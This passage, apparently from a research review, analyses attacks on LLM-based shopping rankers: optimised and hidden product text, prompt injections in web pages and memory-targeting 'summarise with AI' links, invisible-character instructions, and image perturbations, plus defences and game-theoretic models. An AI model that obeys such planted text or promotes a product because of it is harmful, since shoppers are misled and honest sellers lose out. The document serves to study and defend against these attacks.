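| Tree search | 88% | 57% | 40% |
| Standard instruction | 59% | 44% | 15% |
| StealthRank | 77% | 2% | 1% |
| RAF | 77% | 2% | 2% |
| STS | 71% | 1% | 1% |

The standard instruction lost the most. It was the same for every product and unrelated to the shopper's request, so adding it made the description a poorer match. CORE's reasoning text repeats the request several times, which helped the retriever find it, and it did slightly better in the full test than in the fixed one.

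The gradient-based attacks (StealthRank, RAF and STS) hardly worked in this system, even though Yin and colleagues had optimised them on the same Qwen3-8B model. They say the attacks largely fail before they reach the generator, but success rates were also about 2% or less in the fixed test, where retrieval could not remove the texts, which suggests a different explanation. One likely reason is that the texts were optimised for the generator's task, and the reranker uses a different prompt.

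The figures for CORE and tree search are much lower than the 80% first-place rate in CORE's own tests, even though Yin and colleagues counted any of three places as a success. However, they used only one small model, and the listings contained little beyond titles and descriptions.

Ordinary GEO can fail in the same way. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) tested edits written without knowledge of the user's query. In 5.8% of cases, the edited document fell from tenth to eleventh during reranking and missed the cutoff for the generator. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) reports that editing only the body text in these tests reduced appearances in the retriever's top 20 by about 9% and final citations by 6%.

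But better-targeted edits can help at both stages. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) tested an editing system called AgentGEO with a retriever that matches words. In one setting, the share of target pages that reached the generator rose from 51.7% to 67.4%, and the share cited in the final answer rose from 43.6% to 59.8%. Most of the increase in citations came from better retrieval. A search stage therefore offers little protection against a seller who writes for likely queries.

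### Cases in commerce

Companies are already trying to influence assistants, though the best-documented cases do not involve optimised product descriptions. Over 60 days, security researchers at Microsoft found 50 different promotional prompts from 31 companies in links in email traffic. Many websites presented such links as buttons for summarising a page with AI. Clicking one opened an assistant with a prompt already filled in, including an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, and free tools for making these links were available online.

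These prompts target an assistant's memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations. They require the user to click, and they try to influence later answers regardless of what is on the product page. Microsoft documented attempts and reported that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, but it did not measure how many recommendations changed.

A Chinese television investigation in March 2026 came closer to the web attacks in the experiments. Reporters for China Central Television's annual consumer rights programme used a commercial GEO service to promote an invented smart wristband, the Apollo-9, whose supposed features included quantum-entanglement sensors. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, reports that two mainstream AI models began recommending it within hours after more than a dozen articles were uploaded. Caixin Global's *How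 Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) says it took days. ByteDance said GEO systems did not affect its Doubao chatbot, and Alibaba said they did not affect the core reasoning ability of its Qwen model.

The demonstration shows that false pages can get through live retrieval, which most of the experiments left out. However, it was staged, and the reports give no success rate over repeated queries. The service was commercial. China Media Project (2026) describes GEO subscriptions on Chinese shopping sites that cost between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765) for three months. One provider told the broadcaster that it had served more than 200 clients and guaranteed a top-three position on any AI platform. That is a sales claim, but it shows that businesses pay for this kind of influence.

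Assistants also recommend fraudulent shops even when there is no sign that anyone has manipulated the ranking. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a study in which the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Risky sites, such as shops that impersonated real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included such a site, 57% recommended shopping there and only 9% warned against it.

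Those figures measure how often the chatbots showed unsafe shops. A fake shop can appear simply because its name and pages match the query, especially when a small brand has few genuine pages competing with it. Counting one of these answers as ranking manipulation would require evidence that someone wrote or changed text to influence the assistant, and ideally a comparison with the same page without that text. Landymore's account of the study contains neither.

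## What "imperceptible" means, and to whom

A platform can remove manipulative text once someone notices it, so papers on ranking manipulation often describe their edits as stealthy or imperceptible. These words can mean three things. An edit is unseen if people looking at the page can't see it, unremarkable if people read it and find nothing odd, and unflagged if an automated filter lets it through.

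Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. Readers can't see a command in white letters on a white background, but a program that reads the page's source finds it as easily as any other text. Gibberish is visible to everyone, but a keyword filter rarely catches it. Only about 1% of the STS sequences that Tang and colleagues optimised on Llama-3.1-8B for products from the RAGDOLL dataset contained a banned promotional word. Fluent false praise can be both unremarkable and unflagged. For instance, RAF invented a Pulitzer Prize for a novel, a claim unlikely to trigger a perplexity filter or raise the suspicions of a shopper who had never heard of the book.

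### What a browser displays and what a model receives

A browser displays only part of the text in a web page's source. The rest includes developers' comments, image descriptions and metadata, such as a summary for search engines. Page authors can also hide ordinary text. *PhantomLint* (2025), a paper on detecting hidden prompts, lists several methods, such as shrinking the text or covering it with an image. A program that extracts a page's text for a language model may keep all of this, so a seller can write to the model in text that shoppers don't see. Whether shoppers notice the text also depends on how they read the page, because screen readers read image descriptions aloud to blind shoppers.

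In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) measured how often websites contain instructions to AI systems. They searched 1.2 billion pages from a public web archive for nearly 4,000 typical phrases, added results from two other sources, and checked the matches, confirming about 15,400 instructions. In the archive, roughly one page in 124,000 contained one. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that browsers don't display, and styling hid many of the others. Around 1,500 were meant to manipulate reputations. One message, repeated on 540 pages of a single site, told AI systems to treat the page as the authoritative source on its topic and to trust no other. The search couldn't find hidden praise that contains no instruction, so the study doesn't measure how many sellers hide promotional claims.

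The instructions rarely worked. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, the highest compliance rate was 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. The rate was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the models also received the page's structure, which can show that a sentence came from a comment or a metadata field. Software that converts a page to plain text removes this clue, which matters unless it also removes the text that isn't displayed. Hidden claims may work better than hidden instructions, as they did in SIREN's link and image labels.

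Text can also contain invisible characters, such as those that control how neighbouring letters join. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, hid instructions made of such characters inside trivia questions and tested whether five models from OpenAI and Anthropic would follow them. Without hints or the ability to run code, the models complied at most 1.1% of the time. When they could run code but had no hints, the rate was between 0% and 11%. It approached 100% only for some models that could run code and had been told about the hidden characters. A seller who controls only a product description can't arrange those conditions.

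These low rates apply to messages that a model has to decode. Invisible characters could also shift a ranking without carrying a message, just as gibberish does. Graves cites earlier work by Gao and colleagues, who used invisible characters to get past models' safety training by changing how the models split text into tokens.

A platform can counter much of this by normalising text, or converting it to a standard form, before the model reads it. It can delete invisible characters and replace lookalike letters with the usual ones without having to decide whether anyone meant to attack. However, Graves warns that deleting every invisible character would damage some Indic scripts and emoji made of several joined symbols.

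A platform can also compare the text that a person sees with the text that the model receives. This can reveal hidden text however the author hid it. *PhantomLint* argues that detectors need to work regardless of the hiding method because there are so many. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) describes one in which an altered font displays different letters from those in the underlying file. A search for white or tiny text would miss this, but the comparison would catch it. A mismatch doesn't prove manipulation, since honest pages also contain metadata and image descriptions. An online marketplace can avoid most of the problem by giving its model exactly the description it shows shoppers.

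### Small changes to item titles

Neither remedy affects misleading text in plain view. In *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested visible edits by changing a few words in item titles. The systems they attacked predict what each user will like from the titles of items in that user's history, rather than answering a shopper's request. The main one, RecFormer, ranks an entire catalogue. Zhang and colleagues used Amazon data on sports goods, beauty products and toys, and chose a random 10% of the items as targets.

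The most effective method tested on RecFormer, TextFooler, finds the words in a title that most affect the score, tries replacements with similar meanings, and keeps those that help. It needs the model's scores but not its weights, and it used about 84 to 104 queries per title. A second method introduces typos. The table shows exposure, the share of users for whom the item appeared among RecFormer's top 50 recommendations.

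| Title | Sports | Beauty | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.28% | 0.46% | 0.44% |
| Positive words added | 0.24% | 0.39% | 0.44% |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 to be more attractive | 0.29% | 0.58% | 0.55% |
| Typos | 1.49% | 2.13% | 1.60% |
| Similar words (TextFooler) | 1.55% | 2.84% | 2.23% |

TextFooler increased exposure five- or sixfold, although the items still reached few users. Ordinary promotional wording had much less effect and sometimes reduced exposure, so most of TextFooler's gain came from searching for words that the recommender, RecFormer, favoured. When Zhang and colleagues trained RecFormer further on each dataset, TextFooler still roughly quadrupled exposure. Edits optimised on RecFormer did not increase exposure on two recommenders built on a different language model, LLaMA.

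Zhang and colleagues describe the altered titles as acceptable or imperceptible to people, but they relied on perplexity, the number of changed words, and two measures of similarity to the original title, and did not ask people to judge the titles. TextFooler changed an average of 3.4 to 3.7 words per title, which is more than a third of a ten-word title. One published example replaces part of a toy range's brand name. Another calls a children's tablet a table, which raised the product's exposure from 0.8% to 7.7%. A shopper would probably notice that something was wrong, though they might blame a poor translation.

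The perplexity figures illustrate how unreliable this proxy is for titles. TextFooler reduced average perplexity from 2,159 to 2,071 for sports goods and from 4,060 to 3,702 for toys, so by this measure the altered titles in these two categories were more natural than the originals. For beauty products, perplexity rose from 612 to 961. Titles are mostly strings of brand names, sizes and model numbers, so a language model assigns them low probability even when they look normal to shoppers.

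As a defence, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 correct the titles. For sports goods, this reduced the exposure of titles with typos from 1.49% to 0.35%, but it barely affected titles altered by TextFooler, which replaces words; their exposure fell only from 1.55% to 1.51%. A corrector can restore a misspelt word by using the standard spelling, but a replacement word is already spelt correctly, and nothing in the title shows which word it replaced.

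Some evidence on whether people notice word substitutions comes from academic peer review. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), people with experience of academic writing were shown pairs of papers and tried to identify the altered one. They found synonym substitutions difficult to spot, even though they knew one paper in each pair had been altered. This result may not carry over to product titles, since a strange word is much easier to overlook in a long paper than in a ten-word title.

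### Changes to product images

Some rankers also take product photographs as input. Du, Yu and colleagues (2026) attacked one such ranker, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in *Multimodal Generative Engine Optimization* by editing both the image and the text of a listing. If the pixel changes are small enough, people can't see an image edit even though the browser displays it in full.

This white-box attack uses gradients to adjust pixel values so that the model is more likely to rank the target item first, with penalties for large or abrupt changes. It alternates these steps with a version of StealthRank that adds text to the description. In lists of ten products, the target rose an average of 0.73 places with the text alone, 1.30 with the image alone, and 2.25 with both, or an NRG of 0.25. When commercial models rewrote the text and edited the photograph without feedback from the ranker, the gain was only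 0.30 places.

Du and colleagues have reasonable evidence that image edits can change how this ranker orders products, but little evidence that the edits are imperceptible. Their penalties discourage large changes but set no limit on them, and they did not test the images on human viewers. Some products rose substantially only when the image had conspicuous flaws. In one published case, a product rose from tenth to first with distortions that Du and colleagues call clearly noticeable. Their sample text for a children's basketball is also missing several words.

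They say the two kinds of edit reinforce each other, because the combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains. The difference is only 0.22 places, measured on one model with no estimate of uncertainty, so it could easily be noise.

### Rewritten descriptions that people accept

*Virus Cascade* (Hao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has better evidence on whether people notice. Its attack, VirusCascade, targets recommenders that keep written notes about each user and item and revise them after each interaction. The attack rewrites the target item's description and adds fake users, equal in number to 5% of the real users, whose activity leads from popular items to the target.

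To rewrite the description, an LLM reads the descriptions of ten popular items and summarises why people buy them. It then writes several versions of the target's description, some including those reasons. The method picks a version that covers the reasons, reads naturally and stays fairly close to the original, and edits it lightly. It never queries the victim system about the draft. A human copywriter could do much the same by studying best-sellers.

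The victim systems ranked 100 candidates for each user. Under attack, the target item reached the top 20 for an average of 38.4% of users across three systems and two Amazon datasets. Hao and colleagues don't report a rate without an attack, but if the target was always among the candidates, a random order would put it in the top 20 for 20% of users.

Most of this gain depended on the designed activity of the fake users. When the fake users behaved randomly and only the description was designed, the average fell to about 12%, so a seller who copied only the writing method should not expect the full gain.

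The rewritten descriptions had ordinary perplexities. For CDs and vinyl records, they scored 32, while the originals averaged 29 and ranged from 10 to 90. For films and television, they scored 39, well below the originals' average of 73. But text from DrunkAgent, a rival method that searches for trigger text, was also within the originals' range, scoring about 50 on both datasets.

Hao and colleagues then asked 20 people to judge 120 descriptions of CDs and records each, divided equally among originals and the two methods.

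| Description | Flagged as manipulated | Factual consistency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.3% | 4.31 |
| VirusCascade | 21.9% | 4.16 |
| DrunkAgent | 28.7% | 4.02 |

People flagged nearly one in five honest descriptions, so one reader's flag was weak evidence of manipulation. They flagged DrunkAgent's texts more often, even though the perplexity of those texts was also in the normal range.

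Hao and colleagues report no significant difference between VirusCascade and the originals, but they tested only factual consistency. People made 800 judgements of each kind of description when flagging them. If those judgements were independent, the true gap in flag rates could plausibly be anywhere from about −1 to 7 percentage points. Judgements by the same person are not independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The study supports the claim that VirusCascade descriptions are hard to recognise, but it doesn't show that people can't tell them from the originals at all.

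A description can also be "unremarkable" after heavy rewriting. On a scale where 1 means identical text, the new descriptions of CDs and records scored 0.32 for overlap with the originals in single words and 0.11 in pairs of words. Anyone who compared the two versions would notice the rewriting at once.

### How much of the evidence comes from people

Among the studies of product text, only VirusCascade and CORE asked people to judge altered descriptions alongside unaltered ones. In both, people suspected the least conspicuous altered descriptions only slightly more often than the unaltered ones. The human tests of StealthRank and RAF included no unaltered descriptions, so they can't show whether either method's texts would pass as unaltered.

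The rest of the evidence comes from proxies. Perplexity directly measures whether a text would pass a perplexity filter, but it is only a rough guide to what people would find odd. Zhang et al. and Hao et al. also cite as evidence of stealth that their attacks barely changed the overall accuracy of recommendations. An operator who monitored only accuracy would miss the attacks, but accuracy does not measure how the text reads.

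None of these studies tested people who were shopping. Shoppers would probably notice less than the participants did, because they have not been told to look for manipulation, they expect sellers to praise their products, and those who read only an assistant's answer never see the description. A moderator or a competitor who keeps earlier copies of a listing could notice much more.

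## When editing a description counts as manipulation

A detector needs a rule for deciding which descriptions are manipulative. Such a rule is harder to write for ordinary sellers than for the attacks described so far, which researchers wrote to mislead a ranker. Sellers edit descriptions all the time, usually to sell more, and an example from Nestaas and colleagues shows how close this can be to manipulation. If many shoppers ask for the best and cheapest smartphone, an assistant is more likely to recommend a shop whose page promises exactly that. Search engines have long encouraged site owners to match the wording of queries, so matching it is not manipulative in itself. To object to the page, someone would have to check whether the promise is true.

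An edit could count as manipulation if the seller wrote it for the model instead of the buyer, if it is false or unsupported, if it raises the product's rank without adding relevance, or if it breaks the platform's rules. The table applies these four definitions to five edits that are hard to classify.

| Edit | Written for the model | False or unsupported | Raises rank without relevance | Breaks platform rules |
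|---|---|---|---|---|
| True specification added only for the model | Yes | No | No, if shoppers ask about it | Usually only if hidden |
| Invented statistic | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes, if rank rises | Yes |
| Clearer rewrite with the same facts | Sometimes | No | Disputed | No |
| Harmless nonsense string | Yes | No | Yes, if rank rises | On most platforms |
| Truthful but one-sided comparison | Not necessarily | No | Disputed | Depends on the platform |

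Each definition risks either condemning an edit that helps shoppers or permitting one that most people would want removed.

### Purpose and truth

A buyer and a model usually read the same description, so its wording rarely shows which of them the seller wrote it for. The purpose is obvious only in extreme cases, such as the instructions to assistants that Microsoft (2026) found hidden behind buttons for summarising a page. Text written only for a model can still help the shopper. For example, a tent maker might add the water resistance of the fabric in millimetres. Few campers know what the number means, but a model can use it to give a better answer to someone who wants a tent for heavy rain. An award that a seller invents purely to impress human readers, on the other hand, will mislead the ranker just as much.

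Truth matters more to the shopper, but it is hard to check. A platform could compare a new description with the previous version and flag any number that the old one doesn't support. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026), a benchmark that publishes rewritten product pages on the live web, tests how reliable flags for unfaithful numbers are. But if a seller added a tent's water resistance to its description, that number would be flagged too, and the old description can't show whether it is correct.

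A definition of manipulation that covers only false claims would also permit the nonsense string, which makes no claim. The string can still cause the model to generate a false claim, as when Llama-2's output described a $199 coffee machine to a shopper as relatively inexpensive.

Truthful text can also mislead. A seller could list the three features on which its vacuum cleaner beats a named rival and leave out the five on which it loses. Advertisers often do this to people, but someone who asks an assistant to compare products expects neutrality, and the assistant may repeat the seller's selection as its own. Attacks on rivals are a fairly new problem for search. Nestaas and colleagues knew of no clear technique in traditional SEO for lowering a competitor's page in the rankings, apart from removing links to it.

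### Ordinary rewriting and relevance

A ranker is supposed to put the most suitable products first, so an edit seems manipulative if it raises a product's rank without adding relevant information. The research on ordinary rewriting shows why this definition is difficult to apply.

Aggarwal and colleagues reported in *GEO* (2023) that editing a source could raise its visibility in AI-generated answers by up to 40%. Adding citations, quotations and statistics helped significantly.

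*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) found much weaker effects than *GEO* and attributes the difference to the measure. The main figures in *GEO* were the share of an answer's words that discussed a source, but a model can write at length about a product it ranks fourth. *C-SEO Bench* measured changes in rank instead. GPT-4o-mini edited the descriptions, and a ranker then read about ten products and recommended five. The table shows how many places Amazon products gained on average.

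| Change | GPT-4o-mini as ranker | Claude 3.5 Haiku as ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Summary for the model placed before the description | +0.36 | −0.32 |
| Combined improvement of style and content | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| More authoritative tone | +0.11 | −0.53 |
| Added statistics | −0.07 | −0.82 |
| Unedited product moved to the top of the model's list | +2.77 | +1.61 |

Across six domains, which also included video games, books and three kinds of web search, only three combinations of method and domain produced a statistically significant gain with GPT-4o-mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. (The paper counts 54 combinations for each model, but its tables contain 60.) Even the best edit, the summary, left 61.0% of the Amazon products at the same rank, raised 26.2% and lowered 12.8%. The summary was written for the model, although any shopper could read it.

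In *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) studied only shopping and used stronger models. They collected 13,746 requests from a Reddit forum about durable goods, had an LLM rephrase them for a shopping assistant, and matched each one with ten Amazon listings. For each of 2,000 requests, an LLM rewrote one randomly chosen listing without seeing the request. Five models then ranked the listings: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash.

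When the models were given a one-sentence instruction to make the product rank higher, the result depended mainly on which model did the writing. Averaged over the five rankers, rewrites by Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the product by 0.57 places and those by GPT-5 raised it by 0.56, while those by GPT-4o-mini lowered it by 0.36. A gain of 0.57 places in a list of ten is an NRG of only about 0.06.

Bagga and colleagues also tried 15 instructions that were more specific than the one-sentence version, with GPT-4.1 as the writer, and most did worse. Descriptions in the style of an advertisement fell 1.8 places on average, and those with an authoritative tone fell 0.6. The rankers' prompt also told them to list products whose descriptions looked misleading, which may have led them to rank promotional descriptions lower.

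Another LLM then repeatedly revised each instruction after seeing how the resulting rewrites ranked. Most instructions improved, and they converged on similar advice: keep the facts, use words buyers are likely to use, and organise the text so it is easy to scan. The best revised instruction raised products by an average of 0.29 places. Simply asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 for a better description worked about twice as well.

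These rewrites were supposed to preserve the facts. Three volunteers checked 100 texts produced with one revised instruction and rated their faithfulness to the original listings at an average of 91.1 out of 100. If relevance depends only on the facts, a faithful rewrite that raises a product's rank is manipulation. But the rewrite may have corrected a mistake, if the original was so badly organised that the ranker missed useful information. Or the ranker may favour a certain style. The change in rank alone doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

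An independent judgement of which product best suited each shopper would help to distinguish between these explanations, but the study didn't collect one. In its relevance audits, nearly nine of the ten products in a typical list were judged relevant, so a yes-or-no relevance rating could not determine how to order them.

Under the relevance definition, whether an edit counts as manipulation also depends on the ranker. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised products by an average of 1.12 places on Llama 4 Maverick but lowered them by 0.20 on GPT-5. A seller who posted one of these rewrites could be manipulating one assistant while lowering the product's rank on another.

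Bagga and colleagues conclude that, in their setting, higher ranks came from better content rather than manipulation, partly because the rankers seldom flagged the texts that rose. But the prompt had told the rankers to move manipulative descriptions down, so that instruction itself would tend to lower the rank of flagged texts. The result is good evidence that open manipulation backfires against such a prompt, but much weaker evidence that the unflagged texts were more relevant.

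### Platform rules and consumer law

A platform can avoid some of these arguments by publishing rules and enforcing them. Google defines spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its search systems, including attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers. According to PPC Land (2026), Google added the explicit reference to AI answers in May 2026 but no new prohibitions.

The policy bans keyword stuffing and text hidden solely to manipulate search engines, such as white text on a white background. It permits text that only screen readers can access if it is meant to help their users. The tent maker could therefore add the water resistance to the visible description, but not hide it on the page just to influence the ranking. Outside its specific examples, the policy relies on the word "manipulate", so it can't fully define manipulation.

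Google does not object to optimisation as such. Google (2026) announced a guide to appearing in its AI features. The guide calls such work "still SEO", as quoted in Search Engine Journal.

Microsoft draws a similar line for Bing and Copilot. Search Engine Journal reports that since February 2026 Microsoft's guidelines have recognised GEO by name and advised site owners to state facts directly and put essential information near the top. They also prohibit "artificially engineered language", which covers content designed to trigger citations or AI responses, and attempts to interfere with the language models. An earlier version, quoted in Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines*, warned that prompt injection could get a site demoted or removed from the results. GEO also aims at citations, so a seller's wish to be cited can't distinguish permitted text from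 abuse.

Marketplaces have stricter rules about what a description may contain. Amazon's *Product detail page rules*, as they stood in March 2025, require text to be clearly written, accurate and not misleading. They allow edits only to describe the product better or more accurately, which excludes the nonsense string. The rules also ban all reviews, quotes and testimonials in descriptions, so adding even a genuine expert quotation, one of the edits that *GEO* found effective, would break them.

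Amazon also announced an explicit ban on search rank manipulation from November 2021. Its seller code of conduct forbids attempts to damage other sellers or their listings, which might rule out a one-sided comparison with a named rival, depending on how Amazon interprets it. eBay prohibits anything that manipulates the search or browse experience, such as special characters in titles.

OpenAI's *Commerce policies*, updated in September 2026, require truthful listings and ban misrepresented products, fake reviews and fabricated endorsements. Under OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* (2026), merchants guarantee that the product data they send the company is complete, correct and current. Neither document specifically mentions text written to influence a ranking, although OpenAI can remove a listing for any reason.

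Consumer law also focuses on deception. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, and a 2024 commission rule bans fake reviews, including those attributed to people who do not exist. The invented air fryer customer in CORE's published example would be a clear problem on a real listing.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers false claims and factually correct information presented in a way that is likely to deceive the average consumer and affect a purchase. It also treats some omissions of important information as misleading, so it could apply to a one-sided comparison that would pass a fact check. It is less clear how either set of laws would treat a nonsense string, which gives the consumer no information and affects the purchase only through the assistant.

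### The case for optimisation

Jin and colleagues defend research on CORE partly on fairness grounds. They argue that the order in which a search component supplies products strongly influences the final recommendations, which hurts small businesses and independent creators whose products appear late in the list. A method that improves visibility could help them compete.

Puerto and colleagues' results support part of this argument. Moving an unedited product to the top of the list given to the model helped it far more than any ordinary rewrite did, so a product can lose for reasons unrelated to its quality. Sellers who improve a poor description may also help shoppers by adding facts needed to rank the product.

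The search component may have placed a product last because it matched the request poorly. If added text then lifts that product to first place, the shopper gets a worse match and a better product loses the sale. CORE's experiments promoted whichever product was last, whoever sold it and whether or not it deserved a higher rank. They measured the product's new position but not whether the shopper would have been happier with it. Large companies can use the same method, and a platform can reduce position bias for everyone by shuffling the list. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method creates a risk of manipulation and that the defences they tested are insufficient.

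Optimisation might be fairer if every seller had access to the same tools, and Bagga and colleagues ask whether platforms should provide them. But the gains would then shrink. Positions in a full ranking of ten products always add up to 55, so if one seller gains 0.36 places, the other nine lose an average of 0.04 each. If all ten sellers edit their descriptions, their average gain must be zero. When Puerto and colleagues increased the number of sellers using the same method, early adopters gained, and the average gain fell towards zero as the others joined.

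### When every seller attacks

If all sellers rewrite their descriptions in ordinary ways, they end up roughly where they started, apart from the cost of the work. If they all use attacks, they can end up worse off. Nestaas and colleagues had Bing and Perplexity choose among four competing listings and varied how many carried an attack. A seller did better by attacking, no matter how many competitors also attacked. Yet all the products received fewer recommendations when every seller attacked than when none did. Claude 3 Opus, used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when several listings carried attacks.

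This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each participant gains by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all would be better off if they all held back. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, models it with two sellers of interchangeable products who compete for a market worth 1 in each period. An attack succeeds with probability *p* and costs *c*. If only one seller's attack succeeds, that seller takes the whole market. If neither succeeds, they split it equally. If both succeed, they also split it, but its value falls to a fraction β because the assistant's answers have become less useful. The average payoffs are

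$$
\begin{aligned}
R &= \tfrac{1}{2} && \text{(each seller, if neither attacks)}\\
T &= \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{p}{2} - c && \text{(a lone attacker)}\\
S &= \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{p}{2} && \text{(the lone attacker's rival)}\\
Q &= \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{(1-\beta)p^2}{2} - c && \text{(each seller, if both attack)}
\end{aligned}
$$

Nestaas and colleagues measured recommendations, not profits, so the next table uses made-up values for the success rate (60%), the cost (0.02) and β (0.4).

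| | Seller B refrains | Seller B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller A refrains** | A: 0.50, B: 0.50 | A: 0.20, B: 0.78 |
| **Seller A attacks** | A: 0.78, B: 0.20 | A: 0.37, B: 0.37 |

If B refrains, A earns 0.78 by attacking and 0.50 by refraining. If B attacks, A earns 0.37 by attacking and 0.20 by refraining. A should therefore attack in either case, and so should B, which leaves each with 0.37 instead of 0.50. If β were 1, meaning attacks did no damage to the market, each would earn 0.48, losing only the cost of the attack. This case is closer to what happens when everyone rewrites their descriptions honestly.

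### When sellers might hold back

Sellers who compete repeatedly have a reason to refrain, because an attack today may provoke retaliation tomorrow. In Hu's basic case, both sellers refrain until one attacks, after which both attack in every period. Let δ be the value today of one unit of profit in the next period. Refraining is at least as profitable as attacking if

$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \geq T + \frac{\delta Q}{1-\delta}$$

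which gives

$$\delta \geq \frac{T-R}{T-Q} = \frac{p-2c}{p+(1-\beta)p^2}$$

For the values in the table, the threshold is about 0.69, so sellers will refrain only if a dollar of profit in the next period is worth at least 69 cents to them today. Raising the cost of an attack from 0.02 to 0.10 lowers the threshold to 0.49, so even fairly impatient sellers would refrain.

Making attacks less successful does not always deter sellers from attacking. If δ is 0.70, just above the threshold in the example, a defence that reduces the success rate from 60% to 35% raises the threshold to 0.73 and makes attacking the better choice. The weaker attack brings a smaller immediate gain, but sellers also lose less from the retaliation that follows. In this example, attacking is the better choice only at success rates between about 18% and 54%.

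Hu also considers attackers who can choose how strong an attack to launch. With the same values, they would choose a success rate of about 36%. A defence that capped success at 50% would therefore not affect them, and only a cap below about 18% would deter them from attacking.

The model is simpler than a real marketplace. Its basic version has only two sellers, and each sees whether the other attacked. Sellers on a real platform usually see only that their own product has fallen in the rankings, which could have many causes. Hu accepts that restraint would be harder to sustain under those conditions.

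Realistic values for the model are also hard to find. Pfrommer and colleagues spent $15 to $450 on different providers, and Hu estimates *c* by dividing these amounts by an assumed profit of $1,000 to $100,000. The result ranges from 0.00015 to 0.45, which is too wide to predict what sellers would do. To estimate *p* for some attacks, Hu converts the average rank of a promoted product into a score between 0 and 1. But a product with an average rank of 5.5 in a list of ten would score 0.5 without any attack, so this score overstates how often attacks succeed.

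CORE costs a few cents per product, so *c* would be close to zero for most sellers. The threshold then becomes 1/(1 + (1 − β)*p*), which approaches 1 as the success rate *p* falls. Fear of retaliation alone will therefore rarely deter cheap attacks that only occasionally work.

Platforms can raise the cost of attacking, and Hu suggests penalties that apply even when an attack fails. Suppose a platform catches 10% of attacks and removes the seller's product for one period, so that the seller loses 0.5. The expected penalty is 0.05, which raises *c* in the example from 0.02 to 0.07. With δ at 0.70, sellers would then do better not to attack, whatever the success rate. This assumes the platform never punishes honest sellers. If it also removed 10% of honest listings by mistake, sellers would face the same risk whether or not they attacked, so the penalty would not deter them.

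## How strong and how visible the methods are under one test

The papers that introduced these methods each used their own products, prompts and rankers, so comparing their success rates doesn't show which method is strongest. Nimase and colleagues compared 15 methods under one test, GEO-BENCH, which they published in May 2026 and revised heavily that October. Two of the five authors, Yue Zhao and Xiyang Hu, had also worked on StealthRank, and Hu had worked on RAF.

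Three of the methods (STS, StealthRank and RAF) use the ranker's weights, and tree search uses the ranker's answers. The other 11 use neither. An LLM writes the zero-shot snippet in a single attempt. In the other ten, GPT-4o-mini rewrites the whole description, for example to add citations, quotations or statistics. For "Content Improvement", it is told to make every kind of stylistic improvement at once, and "LLM Guidance" also puts a summary for the ranker in front of the description.

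The test uses 83 lists of seven to ten items, and each item is the target in turn, which gives 729 targets. Of these, 399 come from Ragroll, a shortened version of the RAGDOLL products, and 200 come from a product collection called RewriteToRank. STSData and LLM Rank Optimizer, two small sets of catalogues from Kumar and Lakkaraju's work, supply 30 and 40 respectively. The last 60 come from C-SEO Bench, which includes news articles, debate articles and web pages as well as products.

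The benchmark calculates each method's NRG from median ranks over ten shuffled orders, averages it within each dataset, and then averages the five datasets with equal weight. This weighting strongly affects the score for RAF, which gained 0.18 on Ragroll but lowered the target's rank on two other datasets. RAF's average NRG is 0.026 with equal weight per dataset and 0.097 with equal weight per target.

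### Rank gains on Llama-3.1-8B

The table shows the results with Llama-3.1-8B as the ranker. The last column gives the share of targets that the edit moved into first place from a lower rank.

| Method | Access to the ranker | Mean NRG | Moved to first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | Its answers | 0.179 | 24% |
| Content Improvement | None | 0.125 | 22% |
| Quotations | None | 0.10 | 15% |
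| Citations | None | 0.10 | 12% |
| Statistics | None | 0.09 | 10% |
| Authoritative tone | None | 0.083 | 9% |
| LLM Guidance | None | 0.079 | 15% |
| Zero-shot snippet | None | 0.053 | 7% |
| StealthRank | Its weights | 0.031 | 10% |
| RAF | Its weights | 0.026 | 6% |
| STS | Its weights | 0.013 | 0% |

In a list of ten, an NRG of 0.179 is a gain of about 1.6 places, and 0.031 is just over a quarter of a place. The four rewrites not shown in the table (for fluency, simple language, technical terms and unusual words) had an NRG of at most 0.03 on any of the four LLM rankers in the study.

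Tree search gained far less in this benchmark than the five places that Pfrommer and colleagues recorded on GPT-4 Turbo. They promoted only the lowest-ranked products and allowed the text to include instructions to the ranker. In the benchmark, every product is a target, including those already near the top, and the attacking LLM had to write natural product copy without such instructions.

Querying the ranker still helped. Tree search beat the zero-shot snippet by 0.125, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.108 to 0.144. It found a text that reached first place for 61% of the targets. The search rated each draft on only two list orders, so some of these successes could have been luck, but 78% of those products still ranked first over ten new orders. The search tried an average of 37 drafts per product.

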